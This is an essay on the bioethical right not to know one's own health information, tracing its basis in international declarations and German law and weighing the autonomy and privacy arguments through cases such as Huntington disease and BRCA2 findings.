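# The right not to know in bioethics, and whether it extends to algorithmic inference

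## What the right not to know is and which texts recognise it

The right not to know is a person's claim not to be given unwanted information about themselves. The term comes from bioethics, and the information is nearly always about health, such as a diagnosis, a prognosis or the odds of falling ill in twenty years. Several international instruments and some national laws recognise the right, usually alongside a right to know, which is a person's claim to receive information that others hold about them. Philosophers dispute whether not knowing is a right or only an interest that doctors should weigh against other interests.

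Huntington disease is the standard example. It is an incurable inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age, and takes away control of movement and then of thought. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of having inherited the mutation. A blood test can detect it long before symptoms appear by counting how many times a short sequence of DNA repeats within one gene. People with 40 or more repeats will almost certainly develop the disease if they live a normal lifespan, those with 26 or fewer will not, and the small number in between get a less definite answer. Bioethicists call this a predictive test, one that tells people without symptoms whether they will develop a disease or how likely they are to, and few other predictive tests come as close to certainty.

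A 30-year-old woman whose father has the disease can refuse the test. If she does, no result exists, and her doctors know no more about her future than she does.

She may instead give blood for a test and then decide, during the weeks of waiting, that she would rather not hear the result. Once the laboratory and the clinic have the result, control over her own body no longer helps her, and she needs them not to tell her.

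Or she may never have visited a genetics clinic. She joined a study of heart disease, the researchers sequenced her genome, and one of them noticed the repeats and phoned her. This is an incidental finding, a result about a person that turns up in a test or study with another purpose. She has not refused the information, because nobody asked whether she wanted it. Her interest is in not being approached with information she never sought, and the call alone can defeat it. Given her family history, she can infer most of the result from being asked whether she wants to hear about a genetic finding. An advance refusal would have protected her. This is a statement, made before any result exists, that a person does not want to hear results of a given kind. For her to make one, somebody would have had to raise the subject when she joined the study.

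### What kind of right it is

"Claim" is used here in the strict sense that comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld: a person has a claim when somebody else owes them a duty. The person whom the information describes holds this claim, and whoever has the information and could pass it on owes the duty. In most of the official texts that means a doctor, but a laboratory, a research team or an employer may hold the same facts. The duty is to refrain from telling the person, and it can cover everything about their health or a single item. Anyone is free to leave a letter from the hospital unopened, but under this claim the hospital also may not read it out to them. The holder can waive the right by asking to be told, and can change their mind as often as they like until they are told. Others may override the right in some circumstances, and the texts differ about which. Its defenders mostly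 appeal to autonomy, because they see deciding what to hear about oneself as part of running one's own life.

The right not to know is easy to confuse with confidentiality, which stops information from reaching other people rather than the patient. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* (1981), a statement of professional ethics from the international federation of national medical associations, puts the two in separate clauses. If a clinic told the thirty-year-old woman her result in private, against her wishes, it would violate her right not to know without breaching confidentiality.

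Another clause lets a competent adult withhold consent to any diagnostic procedure or therapy, which covers her refusal of the test. But a patient can also consent to an intervention without wanting to hear about it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on its bioethics convention gives the example of a patient who agrees to the removal of a cyst but does not wish to know what the cyst was, and whose consent is still valid.

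The World Medical Association allows doctors to withhold bad news from a patient in exceptional cases, where the information would create "a serious hazard to his/her life or health". The patient is not told in this case either, but under the right not to know the patient makes that choice, whereas a doctor who withholds a prognosis on medical grounds may be acting against a patient who very much wants to hear it.

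### What the official texts provide

Clause 7(d) of the Lisbon declaration sets out the right: "The patient has the right not to be informed on his/her explicit request ..." The right covers all health information, and danger to the patient's own life does not override it. Because the request must be explicit, the clause helps a woman who has told her clinic not to give her a result, but does little for one who gets a call from a researcher without having made such a request. The declaration guides physicians but is not legally binding on states.

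The declaration is dated 1981, but the right not to know was added later. The World Medical Association's original text had six short clauses, none of which recognised it; the closest was a right to accept or refuse treatment "after receiving adequate information". The association almost certainly added the clause when it amended the declaration in Bali in September 1995, since its 2005 revision was only editorial.

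The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), better known as the Oviedo Convention, is a treaty and the only one of the international texts with real legal force. Article 10(2) begins with the right to know: "Everyone is entitled to know any information collected about his or her health." It then recognises the right not to know: "However, the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." In its commentary, the Council of Europe counts "a diagnosis, prognosis or any other relevant fact" as information, and accepts that patients may have their own reasons for not wanting it.

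The right extends well beyond genetics. *Navigating patients' refusal of information in clinical practice* (Lindberg, 2026) notes debates about HIV results and the risk of psychiatric disorders. It also discusses a fictional patient, Martha, who is 76, on dialysis and has at most a year to live, and who cuts off every attempt to discuss her prognosis. She might still be glad to learn that she could have fewer dialysis sessions, but her doctors cannot find out whether she would without raising the subject she refuses to discuss.

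Article 10(3) of the Convention allows the law to restrict either right "in exceptional cases" and "in the interests of the patient". A state may therefore let a doctor withhold a fatal prognosis from a patient who wants to know it, or inform a patient who has asked not to be told. The Council of Europe's example of the second case is a patient with a predisposition to a disease, where knowing about it "might be the only way" to take preventive measures that could work. Bioethicists call such a finding actionable, meaning that the disease can be prevented, delayed or treated. No such measure exists for the Huntington mutation, which is partly why it is such a clear example.

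Article 26 also allows restrictions for public safety, the prevention of crime, public health and the rights of others. The drafters exempted several articles from these restrictions, including the ban on genetic discrimination, but not Article 10. *The Right Not to Know in the Context of Genetic Testing*, a chapter in a book on personalised medicine, describes the exceptions to the right as "a very few situations". That seems an optimistic reading of the Convention, because actionable predispositions are a large class and the drafters left each country's law to decide whether a doctor may disclose them to a patient who has asked not to know.

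The Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and each of them must give effect to it in its own law, so how far a patient can rely on Article 10(2) depends a good deal on where she lives.

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) followed seven months later, and the United Nations General Assembly endorsed it in December 1998. Article 5(c) covers "the right of each individual to decide whether or not to be informed", but only of "the results of genetic examination and the resulting consequences". It says this right "should be respected", which is weaker than the "shall" used in the two preceding paragraphs, on risk assessment and consent. UNESCO's Director-General acknowledged in the foreword to its printed edition that the declaration is "an instrument that has no binding force". Article 9 lets national law limit the principles of consent and confidentiality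 for compelling reasons, but it attaches no separate exception to Article 5(c).

*Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know* (Mirshekari and Zargari, 2025) misquotes Article 5(c) as ending with "must be upheld", which turns a recommendation into an obligation. The paper's claim that legal enforcement of the right is inconsistent is better supported.

Germany recognises the right in a binding statute, the Genetic Diagnostics Act (*Gesetz über genetische Untersuchungen bei Menschen*), which the Bundestag passed in 2009 and which took effect in February 2010. Section 9 lists what a doctor must explain before a genetic test, including "das Recht der betroffenen Person auf Nichtwissen" (the person's right not to know, as worded on gesetze.legal). This expressly includes the right to leave all or part of the result unread and to have it destroyed. The provision is more practical than anything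 in the international texts. The doctor must raise the matter before a result exists, when asking cannot hint at what the result is, and must keep a record of having done so. If a patient changes her mind after giving blood, destroying the result also protects her better than withholding it, because no one can accidentally disclose it at a later appointment.

According to *Predictive Genetic Testing*, a briefing from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), the Act covers genetic tests in general, not only predictive ones, both before and after birth. It does not govern research, so it would not restrain the heart researcher with the telephone. Like the UNESCO declaration, it covers only genetic results. Neither would cover a brain scan that showed the shrinkage typical of Huntington disease, but the Oviedo and Lisbon texts would.

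### Why genetics raised the question

Doctors kept bad news from patients long before genetic testing existed. In the 1980s, however, they became able to predict an illness decades ahead without being able to do anything about it. In 1983 geneticists found a DNA marker close to the Huntington gene, and clinics began to offer predictive tests that required blood samples from several family members. After researchers identified the gene itself in 1993, one person's blood was enough. The children of Huntington patients, who previously could only wait to see whether they became ill, now had to decide whether to find out in advance, and a relative, an employer or an insurer might have views on the decision.

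The Council of Europe's drafters singled out genetics as a field where the right not to know was "of particular importance". Earlier methods of detecting inherited disease, they observed, had often allowed doctors to prevent it, but many of the new tests predicted disorders with no effective treatment. They also warned that a result might have implications for the family. Concern about outsiders' use of the tests also shaped the treaty. Article 12 restricts predictive genetic tests to health purposes and health research, and the drafters explained that an employer may not order one for other reasons, even if the applicant agrees.

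Knoppers and Chadwick (2015), in *The ethics weathervane*, trace the right to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human sequence, and to the two texts of 1997. They also describe how the right came back into dispute with whole-genome sequencing, which produces masses of data beyond what the doctor or researcher set out to learn. They expected clinics to spend more time asking people what they do not wish to know.

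Much of that data is harder to interpret than a Huntington result. In *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, Hofmann (2016) retells the case of Jennifer, a healthy 39-year-old who took a test for two breast-cancer genes and accepted an offer to check some twenty others. The breast-cancer genes were clear, but another gene carried a mutation that often leads doctors to advise removing the stomach in families with a history of stomach cancer. Her family had no such history, and nobody could tell her what the finding meant. Hofmann argues that a result like this hardly counts as knowledge, so a person may decline it without relying on an elaborate right not to know. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, by contrast, had recommended that laboratories look for mutations in 56 genes during sequencing and report them whatever the patient preferred, reasoning that doctors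 could act on them. Knoppers and Chadwick report that by 2015 American policy had begun to recognise the right as well.

In all these cases, somebody took a sample or ordered a test. An algorithmic inference is a conclusion about a person that a computer model produces from data that do not state it, such as an estimate of someone's dementia risk from recordings of their voice. It reopens the question because the data may come from an activity unrelated to health, so that the person had no test to refuse, no reason to refuse the information in advance, and perhaps no idea that there was anything to know.

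## Whether autonomy supports a right to stay ignorant

Defenders of the right not to know mostly base it on autonomy, and many philosophers who reject the right also appeal to autonomy. Both sides think competent adults should govern their own lives, but they disagree about whether a person can do so while declining to hear facts that bear on how her life will go.

### The argument for the right

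The argument that autonomy supports a right to stay ignorant starts from the premise that competent adults may direct their own lives so long as they do no serious harm to others. What they know about their health changes those lives, because it affects, for example, whether they have children or whether they see a dropped cup as a symptom. Deciding what to learn about oneself is therefore part of directing one's life, and a doctor who announces an unwanted result takes that decision away from the patient.

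Takala (1999), in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed*, treats the right to know one's own genetic make-up as self-evident and argues that a liberal society should also recognise a right to remain ignorant of it, unless grave harm to others would follow. Her argument does not require people who stay ignorant to choose wisely, since "people are allowed to be foolish in liberal societies" (quoted in Dive 2021, *From a Right to a Preference*). Nobody can know everything relevant to a decision, so in her view people may choose which information to base it on.

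The bioethicist Roberto Andorno made a similar case in 2004, with an example that Davies and Savulescu retell in *The Right Not to Know* (2021). Peter joins a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease and declines to hear whether he carries one. If the researchers tell him anyway, even with good intentions, they make a decision that was his to make. As Schaefer and Savulescu observe in *The Right to Know* (2018), they also take away his choice between knowledge and ignorance. If they stay silent, he can usually still ask for the result later. Andorno adds that a patient has to activate the right by an explicit choice, as one would expect of a right based on respect for choices.

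The argument from autonomy is weakest where it moves from a freedom to stay ignorant to a claim on other people. Takala reaches the right largely by refuting the idea that people have a duty to know. Dive objects that this is a fallacy, because a duty to know would rule out a right to ignorance, but the absence of the duty does not establish the right. The objection is sound, though it refutes less of Takala's argument than Dive allows. In Hohfeld's scheme, a person with no duty to learn something is by definition at liberty not to learn it, so Takala does establish the freedom to leave the hospital's letter unopened. She has not shown that the doctor must keep quiet. To show that, defenders need Andorno's idea that telling people something takes away their decision about whether to know it. They must also show that this decision is worth protecting even when it is a decision to stay ignorant.

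### The argument that ignorance defeats autonomy

Opponents argue that autonomy does not justify protecting a choice to stay ignorant. In their view, people cannot govern their lives without relevant information, so a person who chooses ignorance gives up the autonomy that was supposed to justify her choice.

In 1984, David Ost gave the most extreme form of the autonomy argument against a right not to know, writing about medical decisions in general. As Dive reconstructs it, autonomy requires rationality, and refusing relevant information is irrational, so a patient who refuses it is not autonomous. Ost also holds that people have rights because they are autonomous. On this view, anyone who exercised a right not to know would lose the basis for having rights, so the right is incoherent. The same reasoning would take rights away from anyone who makes an irrational decision about their health.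 But people make such decisions every day and keep their rights, and a patient may refuse an operation even for a bad reason.

Rosamond Rhodes offered a more careful version in 1998. She draws on Kant, and treats self-government as a duty as well as an entitlement. Someone who declines significant genetic information is, in her comparison, like a driver who puts on a blindfold. In a passage that Davies and Savulescu quote, she writes that in choosing ignorance "I am choosing to leave whatever happens to chance", and concludes that autonomy cannot be the ground both for determining one's own course and for not determining it. Her duty extends only to information that is likely to make a significant difference to a person's decisions and that she can get with reasonable effort. (Rhodes also appeals to what people owe their relatives, which is a separate argument.)

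The blindfold analogy fits a preventable cancer better than it fits Huntington disease, which can't be prevented. But Davies and Savulescu rightly point out that knowing about an incurable disease can also be useful. Someone who will almost certainly not reach old age has reason to save, work and plan differently from someone who may.

John Harris and Kirsty Keywood (2001) accept that people can autonomously restrict their own future autonomy, for instance by joining the army or a religious order, but they think ignorance of crucial facts is different. In their example, as Dive retells it, a patient's blood is mistakenly tested for HIV, and the doctor learns that the result is positive. The patient has said that they do not want to know their HIV status. They want to keep having unprotected sex with several partners, but they also want not to harm them. Without knowing the result, the patient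 will probably harm those partners, which is what the patient most wants to avoid.

This is the opponents' best case, because it rests on the patient's own wishes rather than a philosopher's standard of rationality. But some of its force comes from the danger to the partners, which might justify telling the patient even if autonomy favoured silence.

Harris and Keywood also appeal to the right to free speech against any right to ignorance, an argument that does not depend on autonomy. Harris (2020) returns to it in *Is there a right not to know?*, rejecting both a moral and a legal right because it would conflict with everyone's right to free and honest expression. The argument seems weak when applied to doctors, since few people think free speech entitles a doctor to give a patient's result to a newspaper, even though she would be speaking honestly.

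Davies and Savulescu note that the modest form of the autonomy argument against the right not to know shows only that the right cannot be based on autonomy, so a defender could still base it on privacy or the patient's welfare. To show that no such right exists, an opponent must also argue that autonomy normally outweighs those values. Dryla (2012), in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia*, a Polish critique of Harris and Keywood, concludes that autonomy as they understand it cannot be the supreme value of medical ethics.

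### Two meanings of autonomy

Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Husted (2014), in *Autonomy and a right not to know*, separates a "thin" conception, roughly making one's own choices, from a "thick" one, living by one's own settled aims after reflecting on what they are. On the thin conception, as Dive explains it, the doctor's job is to supply the relevant information and let the patient choose. On the thick conception, the doctor helps the patient work out what she values and what her options are, and extra information may or may not help with that.

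If the woman whose father has Huntington disease refuses the result, the choice is plainly her own, but whether it also serves her settled aims depends on what those are. Davies and Savulescu imagine a patient with a serious genetic condition who badly wants children and knows that she could not bring herself to have them after a diagnosis. If the woman is like this patient, ignorance helps her live the life she wants. But if she wants above all not to pass the mutation on, refusing the result makes that harder.

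Andorno mainly defends the choice itself. Harris and Keywood say outright that autonomy is more than liberty, and they object that the HIV patient's refusal frustrates one of the patient's own aims. So a defender who says that a patient decided for herself and a critic who says that she now can't run her life properly may both be right. Rhodes adds a duty to govern oneself, which a person could fail to meet even while choosing freely and getting exactly what she wants.

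The two conceptions do not correspond exactly to the two sides, however. Husted associates the thin one with disclosure, since people need information to base their choices on. But Beauchamp and Childress's bioethics textbook, which Dive treats as the standard thin account, expressly gives patients a right to decline information. Takala defends the right not to know by appealing to a sense of self-determination richer than freedom of choice. Whether autonomy supports the right therefore depends on what a particular piece of information would do for a particular person, as well as on which conception is correct.

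Weil-Dubuc (2014), in *The Constraints of the Right to Know*, similarly objects to the pressure on people to learn their risk of Alzheimer's disease, which advocates present as a way of making them "responsible". He sees this as what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, which means making people free, by force if necessary, whereas negative liberty would mean leaving them alone. The objection is fair against Rhodes but weaker against Harris and Keywood, who appeal to something the patient already wants.

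### Whether one refusal gives up self-government

The most effective reply to the opponents is that a person can make an informed decision to remain uninformed. Davies and Savulescu distinguish decisions about information, such as whether to hear a test result, from practical decisions that use information, such as whether to have children. A woman from a family with Huntington's disease can learn what the disease does, what her odds are and what she would lose by not finding out, and then decline the result. She does not need the result to make that decision well. Some of her later practical decisions will be less informed, but a military recruit also gives up years of choices, and Harris and Keywood accept that his enlistment can be autonomous.

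Taylor (2024) notes in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that Rhodes is not committed to saying that the decision to avoid information itself lacks autonomy. The philosopher Jason Hanna has pointed out that if such decisions lacked autonomy, nobody could ever voluntarily choose not to inform themselves.

The next disagreement is about how much the ignorance damages autonomy afterwards. Rhodes writes of following "a path without autonomy", and Harris and Keywood of a person who "is not in a position to be self-governing". Both phrases suggest that one missing fact could end self-government altogether. Davies and Savulescu test this with two people who lack the same fact. Joe lives today and refuses a Huntington test, while Elizabeth lived in the late nineteenth century, when no test existed. If Joe cannot govern his life without the result, neither could Elizabeth,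 nor could almost anyone else before modern genetics. An opponent might answer that only obtainable information counts, as Rhodes's condition about reasonable effort suggests. But then Joe would lack autonomy while Elizabeth had it, even though he may know everything she knew and a good deal more. Each new test would also reduce the number of autonomous people.

Rhodes could say that Joe, unlike Elizabeth, has neglected something, but that would be a point about his duties and would abandon the claim that he is unable to run his life. Davies and Savulescu conclude that autonomy comes in degrees. Joe has somewhat less of it than he could have had, but he knows that he has a 50% risk and can spend, save and plan accordingly. Anyone who objects that this is still too little would have to say that people must always have as much autonomy as possible, which would require them to spend their lives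 collecting facts.

Taylor goes further and denies that ignorance reduces autonomy at all. Suppose Courtney refuses to store anything that once belonged to a dictator, and Candace asks her to keep some antique skis that Stalin owned. If Candace knows who owned them and hides it, she is steering Courtney's decision, and Taylor agrees that Courtney is then not directing herself. If neither of them knows, nobody is steering Courtney, and on Taylor's view her decision is no less her own, though she may not have consented to storing Stalin's skis. If Taylor is right, opponents of a right not to know lose their main premise. But a doctor would still have to ask whether the patient understood enough for her refusal to count as consent to not being told.

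John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge has been the usual test of how much a person must know to choose autonomously. Mill thought that you may hold back a traveller who is about to step onto the bridge unaware of the danger, but that once he understands your warning you must let him cross, however foolish he is. Ost took this to show that Mill's kind of liberty does not protect uninformed decisions. Davies and Savulescu argue instead that you may seize the traveller because you can safely assume that he minds falling into the river more than he minds being grabbed. Nobody can safely assume that everyone at risk of Huntington disease minds ignorance more than bad news. There is also usually no hurry, since a patient can nearly always hear a result later.

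They then consider a harder version of the example, in which the traveller already knows that the bridge is rickety, and an engineer who has tested it knows whether it will hold him. It would be bizarre for him not to ask, unless he would cross whatever the answer, for example because the love of his life is on the far side or because what is behind him is too appalling to face. They infer that refusing certainty may be autonomous if there is "some genuinely good reason" to stay with probabilities, and that where fear is the motive, doctors should address the fear if they can. Requiring a good reason is odd in a theory derived from Mill, who let the informed traveller cross for a bad one. A defender of the liberal view should probably reject this requirement and ask only that the patient understand what she is turning down.

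That requirement still rules out some refusals. If a doctor says only that "something has come up" in a patient's results, and the patient at once refuses to hear more, Davies and Savulescu do not think she has made even a minimally informed decision. They consider giving patients an absolute veto anyway, to protect them from doctors who might abuse their power over information, but reject it as excessively cautious. A veto would interfere with quite basic medical work, and some of the burden would fall on patients with less extreme preferences.

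### Refusing information and refusing treatment

Defenders of the right often argue that if a competent adult may refuse a life-saving operation, she may also refuse life-saving information. Berkman's *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?* describes how several critics of mandatory disclosure reasoned this way when American geneticists proposed reporting certain findings regardless of patients' preferences.

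Dive replies that a patient who refuses treatment knows what she is refusing, because her doctors have told her what is wrong, what they could do and what will probably happen if they do nothing. Someone who refuses every finding from a genome sequence does not know whether she has refused news of a preventable cancer, an untreatable dementia or nothing important. The range of possible findings is too wide for her to consider them all beforehand.

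This is a good objection to blanket refusals, but it has little force in the Huntington case, where the woman knows about the disease, her odds and the lack of any treatment. Many cases fall between these extremes. Davies and Savulescu suggest that a doctor can list the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, with their treatments and likely effects, and let her say which she would not want to hear about. She would then know roughly what she was refusing, much as a patient who declines surgery knows the risks but not whether they will happen to her.

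The analogy between refusing information and refusing treatment fails in two other ways. First, the right to refuse treatment protects people from having things done to their bodies, and telling a patient something does nothing to her body. Second, refusing information can prevent a person from making later choices. A woman who learns that she has a high risk of bowel cancer can still decline colonoscopies, but she can't make that decision if she never learns of the risk. Autonomy therefore gives a doctor some reason to disclose an actionable finding to a patient who doesn't want to know, but no such reason to operate on a patient who refuses surgery.

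### Whether it deserves to be called a right

Berkman, whose work includes the 2017 article *Refuting the Right Not to Know*, is the best-known recent critic to build on that difference. A later chapter describes a patient who has her genome sequenced because her doctors suspect a rare disorder, and who ticks a box to decline incidental findings. The doctors discover that she has a high risk of a hereditary colon cancer, which is treatable if caught early but nearly always fatal if caught late.

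Berkman rejects a strong right not to know only for findings with good evidence behind them, about serious disease, where medical action can prevent or reduce the harm. Huntington disease falls outside this group, and Berkman complains that defenders of the right keep using such untreatable conditions to support conclusions about treatable ones. For findings that qualify, Berkman argues that clinics should tell patients in advance that the laboratory will look for and report them, without asking whether the patients object. People often sign consent forms without reading or understanding them, and they change their minds as their lives change, so Berkman fears that asking everyone would lead some patients to give up life-saving information by accident. Doctors do not normally ask permission before mentioning a tumour they notice on a scan taken for another reason, and Berkman sees no good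 reason to treat genetic findings differently.

Berkman still thinks that a patient who raises the matter herself, goes through counselling and does not want to know should not be told. This is close to the World Medical Association's position that patients have a right not to be informed if they explicitly request it. So Berkman's argument, if it works, defeats a duty to ask people what they want to know, but not a duty to withhold information from those who insist. This would disadvantage people who would have declined if asked but would not think to object on their own.

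Dive wants to replace the word "right" with "preference". A right suggests something that overrides nearly every other consideration, and Dive thinks a wish not to know should instead be weighed alongside the others, in conversation with the patient about the life she wants. A doctor might be justified in going against the wish if the finding strongly predicted a disease and reasonable, affordable measures could prevent it. Dive accepts that very few findings, if any, currently meet that standard, and expects doctors will almost always be able to respect the preference.

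Rights do not have to be absolute, which weakens this proposal. The Oviedo Convention and the Lisbon declaration both recognise the right with exceptions. Dive also says that the patient's preference obliges the doctor unless other moral considerations conflict with it, which sounds very much like a right with exceptions. Still, whether it is called a right matters to the patient. Koukouzelis (2019), in *«Τόλμησε να μην γνωρίζεις»* ("Dare not to know"), draws on Gert Helgesson to argue that without a right, people may feel that someone is watching over their choices and will hold back only as long as they choose prudently. Patients have no protection from such oversight if doctors respect their preference only when they think it sensible.

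Dive is more persuasive in denying that the right not to know simply follows from the right to know. A person's freedom to seek information about herself does not oblige anyone else to stay silent. But Dive then treats the right to know as only such a freedom, arguing that a person whose doctor will not sequence her genome can go to a commercial company. This argument does not cover results that already exist. If a hospital has a woman's test result in its files, no other provider can supply it, and Article 10(2) of the Convention entitles her to have it.

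Schaefer and Savulescu argue from the right not to know to a right to know. If telling Peter his result against his wishes takes a decision away from him, then so does withholding it when he wants it. The other usual grounds for the right not to know also support a right to know. Bad news can make people anxious, but so can uncertainty, and someone who underestimates her risk of dementia may fail to arrange the care she will need. They conclude that research participants have a right to any finding about themselves that they can understand, whether or not it is medical. A man paying child support, for instance, has an obvious interest in learning that he is not the father.

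Their argument is aimed at people who already accept the right not to know, and it will not persuade Harris. It implies that those who do accept the right cannot defend it as a way of shielding patients from distress and also appeal to autonomy, because a patient who wants the distressing news has an equally good claim to it. Autonomy supports the person's control over the information, whether she chooses to learn it or not.

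Savulescu's views seem to have changed. In 2001 he and a co-author wrote that "Evaluative choice requires holding true beliefs", in a paper that Davies and Savulescu now count among the influential rejections of the right. Davies and Savulescu propose a compromise. Those who equate autonomy with doing as one prefers should accept that a patient must at least know what she is refusing information about. Those who see autonomy as a duty should accept that people need only enough knowledge to govern their lives. Both sides can then agree on a limited right, although they will set its limits differently.

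Davies had earlier answered another objection to the right, arguing that a patient may have an obligation to know and still have a right that her doctor not tell her. People often have a right to do what they ought not to do. Even if Rhodes is correct that the Huntington patient should find out, a further argument is needed to show that anybody may make her. Harris agrees that a patient could have both the obligation and the right, but he rejects the right for other reasons.

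### How strong a claim, and over which information

Autonomy best supports a right to stay ignorant when a person knows which disease she is at risk of, roughly how high the risk is and what anyone could do about it. A person from a Huntington family who refuses testing meets these conditions about as well as anyone making a medical decision. The result would help her plan, but she knows that and can weigh it herself. A doctor who overrode her for her own good would be replacing her view of a good life with another.

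When a disease is serious and preventable, a clinic has stronger grounds for making disclosure the default and for insisting on a conversation before it accepts a refusal. Berkman and Dive disagree about what should happen if the patient still refuses after that conversation. Dive does not rule out telling her anyway, while Berkman, despite setting out to refute the right not to know, would respect her decision. Berkman's position is better. A patient who understands that she may be refusing news of a preventable cancer is like Mill's traveller, who should be free to cross the unsafe bridge once he has been warned.

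A blanket refusal of whatever sequencing might find expresses a patient's autonomy much less well than a refusal of a specific result, and a doctor who finds something grave and treatable has reason to doubt that the patient meant to refuse that information. This doubt hardly matters for most of the results the refusal covers. Dive points out that genomic results are often so uncertain that they would confuse patients more than guide them, so a doctor can honour the refusal without greatly limiting the patient's ability to plan.

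Autonomy provides very little support for a right not to know when a person has expressed no wish either way. When a researcher phones the woman in the heart study about a finding she never imagined, she has made no decision for him to respect or override. If she has a claim against that call, it needs another basis, such as privacy, which the legal scholar Graeme Laurie appeals to.

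## Privacy, and how to ask people what they want to know without telling them

Most people have never chosen what they want to hear about their own genes. Doctors and researchers could ask them, but asking can reveal much of the information they might not want.

Suppose a second participant in the heart study is a woman of 35 who knows of no cancer in her family. The researchers find that she carries a harmful variant of BRCA2, a gene that helps cells repair their DNA. About two-thirds of women with such a variant develop breast cancer by the age of 80, and about one in six develop ovarian cancer. Regular scans can catch a breast tumour early, and surgery to remove the breasts and ovaries prevents most of these cancers. She can refuse this information only if she knows it exists. But if a researcher phones to ask whether she wants it, she learns that the study has found something, because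 he would otherwise have no reason to call. She can still decline the details, but she may then imagine something worse than a BRCA2 variant.

What the woman learns from the question depends on who else gets it. Some critics overlook this when they conclude that nobody can exercise the right not to know, and that it is therefore no right at all. Hofmann lists their argument among those from feasibility. Suppose the study has 30,000 participants and 100 of them, or one in 300, carry a harmful BRCA2 variant. If the researchers ask only the carriers about BRCA2, anyone who understands how they chose whom to call can be certain that she is a carrier. If they ask all 30,000, her chance stays at one in 300. If they tried to disguise the calls by also phoning 900 participants without the variant, her chance on picking up the phone would be one in ten, thirty times what it was before, and they would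 have frightened 900 people needlessly.

Asking people whether they want to know a result reveals nothing about it as long as the decision to ask does not depend on the result. Clinics can meet this condition by asking before the test. Researchers who did not ask at the start could still write to every participant, but they would have to send 30,000 letters to reach the 100 people concerned, some of whom will not reply.

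### Privacy without a stated wish

In *Genetic Privacy*, Laurie (1997) proposed an answer for people who have never expressed a wish, and he developed it in a 1999 article and a 2002 book. He separates informational privacy, which concerns who may see and use information about a person, from what he calls spatial privacy, which concerns access to the person's self, including the mind. A researcher who phones the woman with her BRCA2 result intrudes on her spatial privacy even if he tells nobody else. She has this interest whether or not she has chosen ignorance, and even if she has no idea that there is anything to know. The researcher should therefore not approach her without a good reason.

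Laurie thinks autonomy handles her case badly. Respecting autonomy requires the researcher to find out what she wants, but asking her defeats the purpose. The researcher can also use autonomy as an excuse to tell her, by saying that the information enlarges her choices. *Privacy and the right not to know* (Laurie, 2014) again argued that privacy is the better framework, though Knoppers and Chadwick note that Laurie makes an exception for people who have already said they do not want to know. In a 2004 reply to Andorno, Laurie agreed that anyone who has an indication of such a wish should respect it, and presented his own account as broader, since it also covers the harder cases.

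It is less clear what kind of interest this is. Laurie (2023), in *More easily recognised than described*, calls privacy a state of separateness "that we are able to choose", but says it is different from autonomy and from control. He points out that under data protection law, people do not keep continuous control over their data, yet they do not automatically lose their privacy. But the woman in the heart study has not chosen her ignorance. Perhaps the most sensible reading is that she should be the one to end it. Even then, an unrequested fact is not always an intrusion. Telling a stranger that their coat is on fire, for example, would not invade their privacy. Privacy gives the researcher a reason to think before he calls, but whether he should call depends mostly on what he has found.

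### What to weigh before making the call

Laurie says that someone deciding whether to tell a person about a health risk should consider seven things: whether a cure exists, how severe the condition is and how likely it is to develop, the nature of the disease, the nature of the test, the nature of any request for the information, whether telling would serve a valid public interest, and how the person might be affected by news they had not sought.

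No treatment removes a BRCA2 variant, but scans and surgery can prevent much of the harm, and Laurie himself counts mastectomy as a "cure". The variant carries a high risk of cancers that are often fatal. Each of her children has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and the most likely public interest in telling her is her relatives' health. The research laboratory may have mixed up two samples, so a clinic should repeat the test on fresh blood, which requires contacting her. She hasn't asked for any information, and the researcher has never met her, so he can only guess how she would take the news. On balance, these considerations favour calling her.

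Because nothing can prevent Huntington disease, the presumption of silence still applies to the participant with that mutation. The difference between the two cases depends mostly on whether the disease can be prevented. Berkman also relies mostly on this distinction, and would probably reach the same conclusion about each woman.

How the person might react is the most doubtful of the seven. In Laurie's example, Nicola has breast cancer and must decide whether to tell her female relatives about the family history. Her sister has a phobia of operations and her cousin is prone to depression. Laurie thinks Nicola might decide not to tell either of them, but because they could die, she would need strong and clear evidence that they would not want to know. A phobia of operations is poor evidence of that. The sister might accept regular scans, and she might overcome her fear once she knew the odds.

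This approach lets other people decide for the woman, and Laurie concedes that guessing at her reaction is arguably "another form of paternalism". He would rather the professional ask what a reasonable person with her characteristics would want, based on anything she has written or said and what her relatives know of her, than apply the medical profession's own standards. He accepts that this reduces the paternalism without removing it. He also considers letting people sue over an unjustified disclosure that caused only distress, since British discrimination law already compensated people for injured feelings. That might deter careless callers, but a researcher who misjudged a stranger could also be sued.

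He replies more fully in *Duty and not Discretion?*, a Progress Educational Trust commentary he wrote with a colleague on whether health professionals should have a legal duty to warn patients' relatives. They argue that assuming people want to know is just as paternalistic as assuming they don't. They would put the burden of justification on whoever wants to disclose, partly because nobody can "unknow" a result.

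Silence is therefore no more paternalistic than disclosure, but that doesn't mean the researcher should stay silent when the considerations are evenly balanced. Disclosure is irreversible, but so is an advanced cancer that the woman could have prevented. She can at least complain about a disclosure, but if the researcher stays silent, she may never learn that he made a decision for her. Laurie's factors are thus best used only when nobody asked the person in time what she wanted to know.

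### What people learn from being asked

Studies can ask participants when they join which findings about themselves they would want to hear. A participant learns from the question only that studies like this sometimes make such findings. If she refuses everything, she can infer nothing from later silence. If she agrees to hear about serious findings and nobody calls, she may conclude that she is healthy, although the researchers may never have looked at the relevant genes.

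The main weakness of an advance refusal is that it can become outdated. A person may sign one at 25, and doctors may learn to treat one of the diseases it covers when she is 40. If researchers then ask whether she still means it, they will alert her that there is something to know, unless they ask every participant the same question at fixed intervals. Laurie was open to Andorno's idea of a register of advance refusals, which researchers could consult without alerting the people who had signed up. But a person's absence from the register would not show that they want to know.

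A consent form can also let people choose by category, for instance accepting news of preventable diseases but not of untreatable ones. When everyone gets the same form, people learn from it what sequencing can detect but nothing about themselves. But if someone ticks only preventable diseases and the researcher later calls, she knows before hearing the result that it is serious and that she can do something about it, which may be a fairly kind way to receive bad news.

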